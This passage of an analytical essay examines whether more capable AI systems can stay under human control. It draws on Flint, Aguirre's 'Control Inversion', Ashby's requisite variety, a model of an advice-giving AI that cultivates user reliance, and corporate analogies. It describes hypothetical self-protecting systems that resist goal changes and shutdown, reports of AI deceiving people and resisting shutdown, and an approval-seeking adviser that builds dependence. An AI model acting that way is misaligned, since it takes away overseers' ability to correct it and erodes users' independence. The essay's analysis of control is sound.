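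Flint therefore distinguishes *robustness*, the variety and size of the disturbances a system can withstand, from *retargetability*, whether a tiny change can give it a different target. Adding the robot makes the system both more robust and easier to retarget. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical robot that also protects its own code.

| What someone does | Ball alone | Ball and robot | Ball and self-protecting robot |
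|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the ball back up the slope | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom |
| Builds a wall across the slope | Stops at the wall | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom |
| Tries to reverse the robot's goal | – | Ends up at the top | Reaches the bottom |

A human intervention is one more disturbance, and a system is hard to control if it still reaches its own target after people have done what they can to stop it. This is close to Armstrong's opposed optimisation power, but it doesn't need a baseline. Flint considers the valley as a whole, so we don't have to decide which part of it is the agent or imagine it without one. (We do have to decide how to describe its states. One reader pointed out that we can make a basin look as large as we like by adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero.)

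More optimisation power would get the ordinary robot over higher walls, making it harder to contain. It would not by itself turn the ordinary robot into the self-protecting one, so anyone making the control argument has to give a reason to expect that change. The usual reason is that an agent is more likely to achieve most goals if it stays in operation and keeps the same goal. Another of Flint's readers suggested a second reason, that useful AI systems have to be robust. An agent that books travel has to cope with full flights, rejected cards and websites that crash. If it learns to carry on despite these, it may also carry on when someone tries to switch it off.

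### The case in "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent AI would end up like the self-protecting robot. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He thinks that meaningful human control of an AI system requires five things:

- *Comprehensibility*: people can understand what the system is doing.
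- *Goal modification*: they can change what it aims at.
- *Behavioural boundaries*: they can set limits on what it does.
- *Decision override*: they can reverse its decisions.
- *Emergency shutdown*: they can switch it off.

Goal modification is a form of steering, and the last three are mainly ways of containing the system. Comprehensibility helps with all of them, because people who can't tell what a system is doing won't know when to intervene.

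Aguirre gives three arguments that superintelligence would make this level of control essentially unattainable. Only one of them is mainly about optimisation power.

| Argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Controlling a superintelligent system means a conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than people | Greater optimisation power, speed and conflicting goals |
| Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for people to direct it | Speed and complexity |
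| Races between developers, pressure to delegate and systems that spread by themselves undermine safeguards | Mostly competition |

The first argument is that a stronger optimiser gets its way. Aguirre says that people would lose a conflict with one "regardless of initial constraints". Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, gives some reason to doubt this, because a large enough handicap lets the weaker player win, even if experts misjudged how large it had to be. But unlike a chess engine, which can't persuade its opponent to give back a missing queen, an AI system might persuade people to relax its constraints.

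*On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already stated a similar conclusion, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Permanent control is a very demanding standard, because a 1% chance of losing control each year adds up to a 63% chance within a century. The same arithmetic applies to a dam or a nuclear arsenal. But if people improve their safeguards enough to halve the risk every year, the chance of ever losing control is only about 2%. The claim therefore depends on whether safeguards can improve as fast as the systems they restrain. In games that researchers have used to test oversight, a weaker overseer succeeds less often as the capability gap grows, so safeguards that don't improve are unlikely to be enough.

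There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. In the 1950s the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. This is his law of *requisite variety*. Suppose a system can cause 64 different problems, people have 8 possible responses, and no response fixes more than one problem. People can then fix at most 8 of the 64. More generally, if $D$ is the number of possible disturbances and $R$ is the number of responses, and no single response ever turns two disturbances into the same outcome, then

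$$\log_2(\text{number of possible outcomes}) \geq \log_2 D - \log_2 R$$

In the example, the disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses remove at most 3, so at least 3 bits, or eight different outcomes, remain. A more capable system can do more things, so $D$ rises while $R$ stays the same.

But the law doesn't require a separate response to each problem when one response solves them all. Cutting the power might solve all 64 problems at once, which is why so much of the debate concerns shutdown. People can control a system far more inventive than they are as long as they have a blunt response that works whatever the system does, are willing to use it, and know when they need to. The first argument has to show that a superintelligent system would deprive them of at least one of these.

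Aguirre supports this argument with reports that AI systems already deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down. These reports are much stronger evidence about what systems try to do than about whether a system could succeed against people determined to stop it.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument assumes that alignment has succeeded. He imagines a rapidly expanding company that runs 50 times faster than its human chief executive. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff would find ways to bypass the chief executive, because otherwise the whole company would keep having to wait. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

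Suppose the chief executive takes six minutes to review a decision, and five hours pass for the staff in that time. If a hundred teams each make one decision per hour of their time, they make 500 decisions during each review, so the chief executive can review only one in 500. This would be true even if the staff were no cleverer than the chief executive and wanted the same things.

Chief executives of ordinary companies can't review every decision either. They set budgets and rules, and appoint people to check that staff follow them. The slow chief executive could do the same with inspectors who think as fast as everyone else. But this works only if the inspectors are trustworthy, so control depends on alignment, which Aguirre wants to keep separate. If the inspectors and staff are aligned, the chief executive may still get the results they want without much say in how it happens. The second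 argument is therefore more convincing as a case that people will lose control of AI systems than as a case that the future will go badly for people.

However, it may matter a great deal to people that they can change their minds. *The Veto Variable*, an analysis of when an AI has reason to avoid human intervention, describes a limiting case in which people have a veto on paper but can never use it. An AI that cared about their welfare could bring this about without harming anyone. An outside observer might see a shutdown button, a list of approved rules and a contented population, and conclude that all was well.

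The third argument needs neither superhuman ability nor superhuman speed. Suppose two companies sell the same service, and one has people approve each of its agents' decisions while the other doesn't. If the second is cheaper and faster and mistakes are rare, the first will be under pressure to drop the approvals. Control that is technically possible may therefore not survive. (Autonomous spread is an exception, because a system needs some ability to keep itself running against people's wishes.)

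Aguirre allows that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence. Developers would have to use formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically, and expand their capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. So although his argument cites fundamental obstacles, it is strongest as a claim about where the present race leads, and it doesn't show that a stronger optimiser can never be controlled.

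### Capability and permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the argument. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping powerful systems under control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that assumption, because a system's power also depends on what people allow it to do. They therefore look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

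Power can depend on access as well as intelligence. A village idiot with the password to an enormous bank account would lose most of his power if someone changed the password, but his intelligence would stay the same. Similarly, a brilliant system that can only suggest edits to a document has very little power to do anything else.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the imminent danger comes from how much control a system has over critical infrastructure, whatever its intelligence. It adds that compulsory delays, such as waiting for authorisation, burden very capable systems disproportionately. Suppose a project takes people 90 days of work and 10 days of waiting for approval. A system that works fifty times as fast still waits 10 days, so it finishes in 11.8 days. It is only about eight and a half times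 as fast overall, and it spends 85% of its time waiting.

On this account, a system that manipulated people into giving it more control would still face institutional and technical barriers. But the paper concedes that its measures would not stop an agent that got past them before anyone could respond and acted at once, so the calculations about delays are relevant only if the system has to wait.

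A different reply is that permissions change. People grant more of them because a capable system is more useful with more access, and because competition encourages it. Withdrawing permission can also become harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. A hospital might be entitled to switch off the software that schedules its operations, but have no acceptable way to schedule them without it. The same paper argues that people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. Approving a decision they can't evaluate gives them very little control.

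Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically become power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The disagreement about permissions is largely about whether people would keep them tight as systems became more capable and useful, which depends on people as much as on AI.

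### Power gained through advice

Allowing an AI system only to talk might be the tightest restriction that leaves it useful. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models an adviser limited in this way and finds that its power can still grow. In the paper's everyday example, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't find the route alone. The person's goals haven't changed, and they were free to ignore the advice at every junction.

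The model tracks $\varepsilon$, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. After each round,

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades, and $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high $\eta$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 100%.

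The paper defines the person's power as the best result they can *guarantee* whatever the adviser says. Suppose the person would always make the right choice alone, and a hostile adviser would always recommend the wrong one. The person can then guarantee the right choice only when they aren't following advice. The table assumes they begin by following advice 10% of the time, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.02$.

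| Rounds so far | Share of choices that follow the advice | Share of right choices the person can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% |

The adviser might always give excellent advice, in which case the person would lose nothing in practice, but they would depend on the adviser continuing to give it.

The paper proves that relying more on the adviser never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever their goal, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. This avoids a weakness of the power-seeking theorems, which rely on assumptions about how likely different goals are.

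Its main result concerns an adviser that maximises the approval it receives. Building reliance can reduce approval now and increase it later. As a simplified illustration, suppose that one reliance-building message in the first round reduces approval by 1 unit immediately and adds 0.15 units in every later round. In a seven-round conversation, the message adds 0.9 units in later rounds, which doesn't make up for the initial loss. In an eight-round conversation, it adds 1.05 units, which does make up for it. The paper proves that a threshold of this kind exists for how much the adviser values future approval. In its worked example, the approval-maximising adviser never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does so in sessions of sixteen.

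So the adviser's behaviour can change sharply without any change in its abilities, rewards or permissions. A limit on its influence certified once, before deployment, doesn't account for how long the relationship will last. A fixed cap on $\varepsilon$ would limit how much of their guarantee the person loses, and resetting the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance, but neither would undo the effects of earlier advice.

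The model is deliberately crude, and the paper doesn't test it on real people. The model also leaves out a common way of using advice. If an assistant recommends an odd detour, a driver might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different way round. People who use advice this way may become more capable without becoming more compliant. But the result still shows that a system's power can change while its permissions stay the same, because people can change how they respond to it.

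### Organisations that outperform individuals

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that the reasoning behind the claim that people will lose control of AI would also apply to large companies. Companies can do things that no individual could, pursue goals that differ from most people's, and seek power. If a more capable agent with different goals always got its way, they should have disempowered everyone else long ago. They do cause plenty of problems, but people and other organisations have mostly been able to deal with them, and many people are glad that companies exist.

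Comparing AI systems with companies shows how people control something stronger than themselves. A regulator with a few hundred staff can discipline a company with a hundred thousand. It doesn't have to outthink the company, because it can call on courts, police and rivals that want the company punished.

But companies are made of people, who can refuse an order, talk to journalists or leave, and who think no faster than the regulator's employees. To double its workforce, a company has to find and train new workers, while an AI system may only need more computers. A superintelligent system might have none of these weaknesses. The example of the slow chief executive is the same comparison with the speeds changed, and its conclusion about control is much less reassuring.

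Human organisations haven't always stayed under control either. The East India Company, which began as a trading business, ruled much of India with its own army before the British government took over in 1858. People who already think companies have too much power may find Grace's analogy more alarming than reassuring.

The objection refutes the claim that *any* advantage in optimisation power is enough to escape control. It is weaker against very large advantages, because no organisation has ever been as far ahead of the rest of humanity as Aguirre expects superintelligence to be. It also suggests that control depends heavily on whether one AI system is far ahead, or many have similar ability and people can set some of them against others.

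### Limits on prediction

Other sceptics doubt that any planner could be as effective as the control argument assumes, because much of the world is unpredictable. In Flint's example of a billiard table, moving one ball slightly while the others are in motion can make them all come to rest in quite different places.

Suppose that each collision multiplies an error in a ball's position by ten, and that a prediction becomes useless when the error reaches 1 cm. A planner who knows the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict four collisions. One who measures it a thousand times more accurately can predict seven. In general, the number of collisions is

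$$n = \log_{10}\frac{\text{largest useful error}}{\text{initial error}}$$

so each further collision requires ten times the accuracy. If politics and markets behave like this, a superintelligent planner might see only slightly further ahead than a good human one. It would also need data that it couldn't get by thinking. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* makes a related point, that a new system starts with the knowledge of its time and can learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow.

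This is a good reason to doubt long, intricate plans that fail if one step goes wrong, but a weaker reason to expect a planner to fail altogether. An optimising system doesn't need to foresee every disturbance if it can correct for them afterwards. The robot in the valley doesn't have to know in advance where someone will build a wall, and a person who can't predict seven collisions on a billiard table can still pick up a ball and put it in a pocket.

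Correction requires being able to observe and act, however, so the objection is strongest when a system has few opportunities to do either. A system that has to get everything right in a single hidden attempt is in a much weaker position than one that people have put in charge of something for years. Unpredictability also affects the people trying to control the system, who may not be able to foresee what it will do and will also need opportunities to notice and correct mistakes.

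### Losing control to weaker systems

One critic of Flint's definition complained that it covers pandemics, since germs can spread from many starting points and despite many attempts to stop them. That complaint is fair if the definition is supposed to pick out agents. But a pandemic can be very hard to control even though germs have no plans, so a system doesn't need to be more intelligent than people to defeat their efforts.

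Chin and colleagues build this possibility into their account of control as setting and achieving goals, which they say has four components. We can illustrate these with a city that uses AI software to order its food:

1. *Setting and changing goals.* If the software starts to fail and the council can't agree on what to do, the city has lost some control.
2. *A working control loop.* Someone or something has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. If sales figures arrive a week late, the orders will be wrong however well the software works.
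3. *Requisite variety.* The city needs enough spare food and enough alternative suppliers to cope with the disruptions it faces.
4. *Alignment between the parts.* The warehouse may save money by keeping little in stock while the shops need full shelves.

A failure in any of these could leave people without food, even though the software has gained nothing and resisted no one. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. They compare someone who controls things but can't get what they want with a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook.

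This differs from Aguirre's account, which is about control of the AI system itself. The city could meet all five of his requirements for its software and still go hungry after switching it off, if nobody remembered how to order food by hand. Or it could fail all five and keep control of its food supply because it had another supplier. Chin and colleagues don't think people need direct control of AI systems to keep control of what they care about.

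Their definition is very broad, and they acknowledge that by it, people have long been losing control of things. But they distinguish between levels. A week of empty shelves is a low-level loss if the city can still decide to change its supplier and then do so. Aguirre is worried about people losing the ability to make such decisions at all. Ordinary faults and bad incentives could partly erode that ability. If the software were also working to prevent the change, the city's chances of making it would depend much more on how capable the software was.
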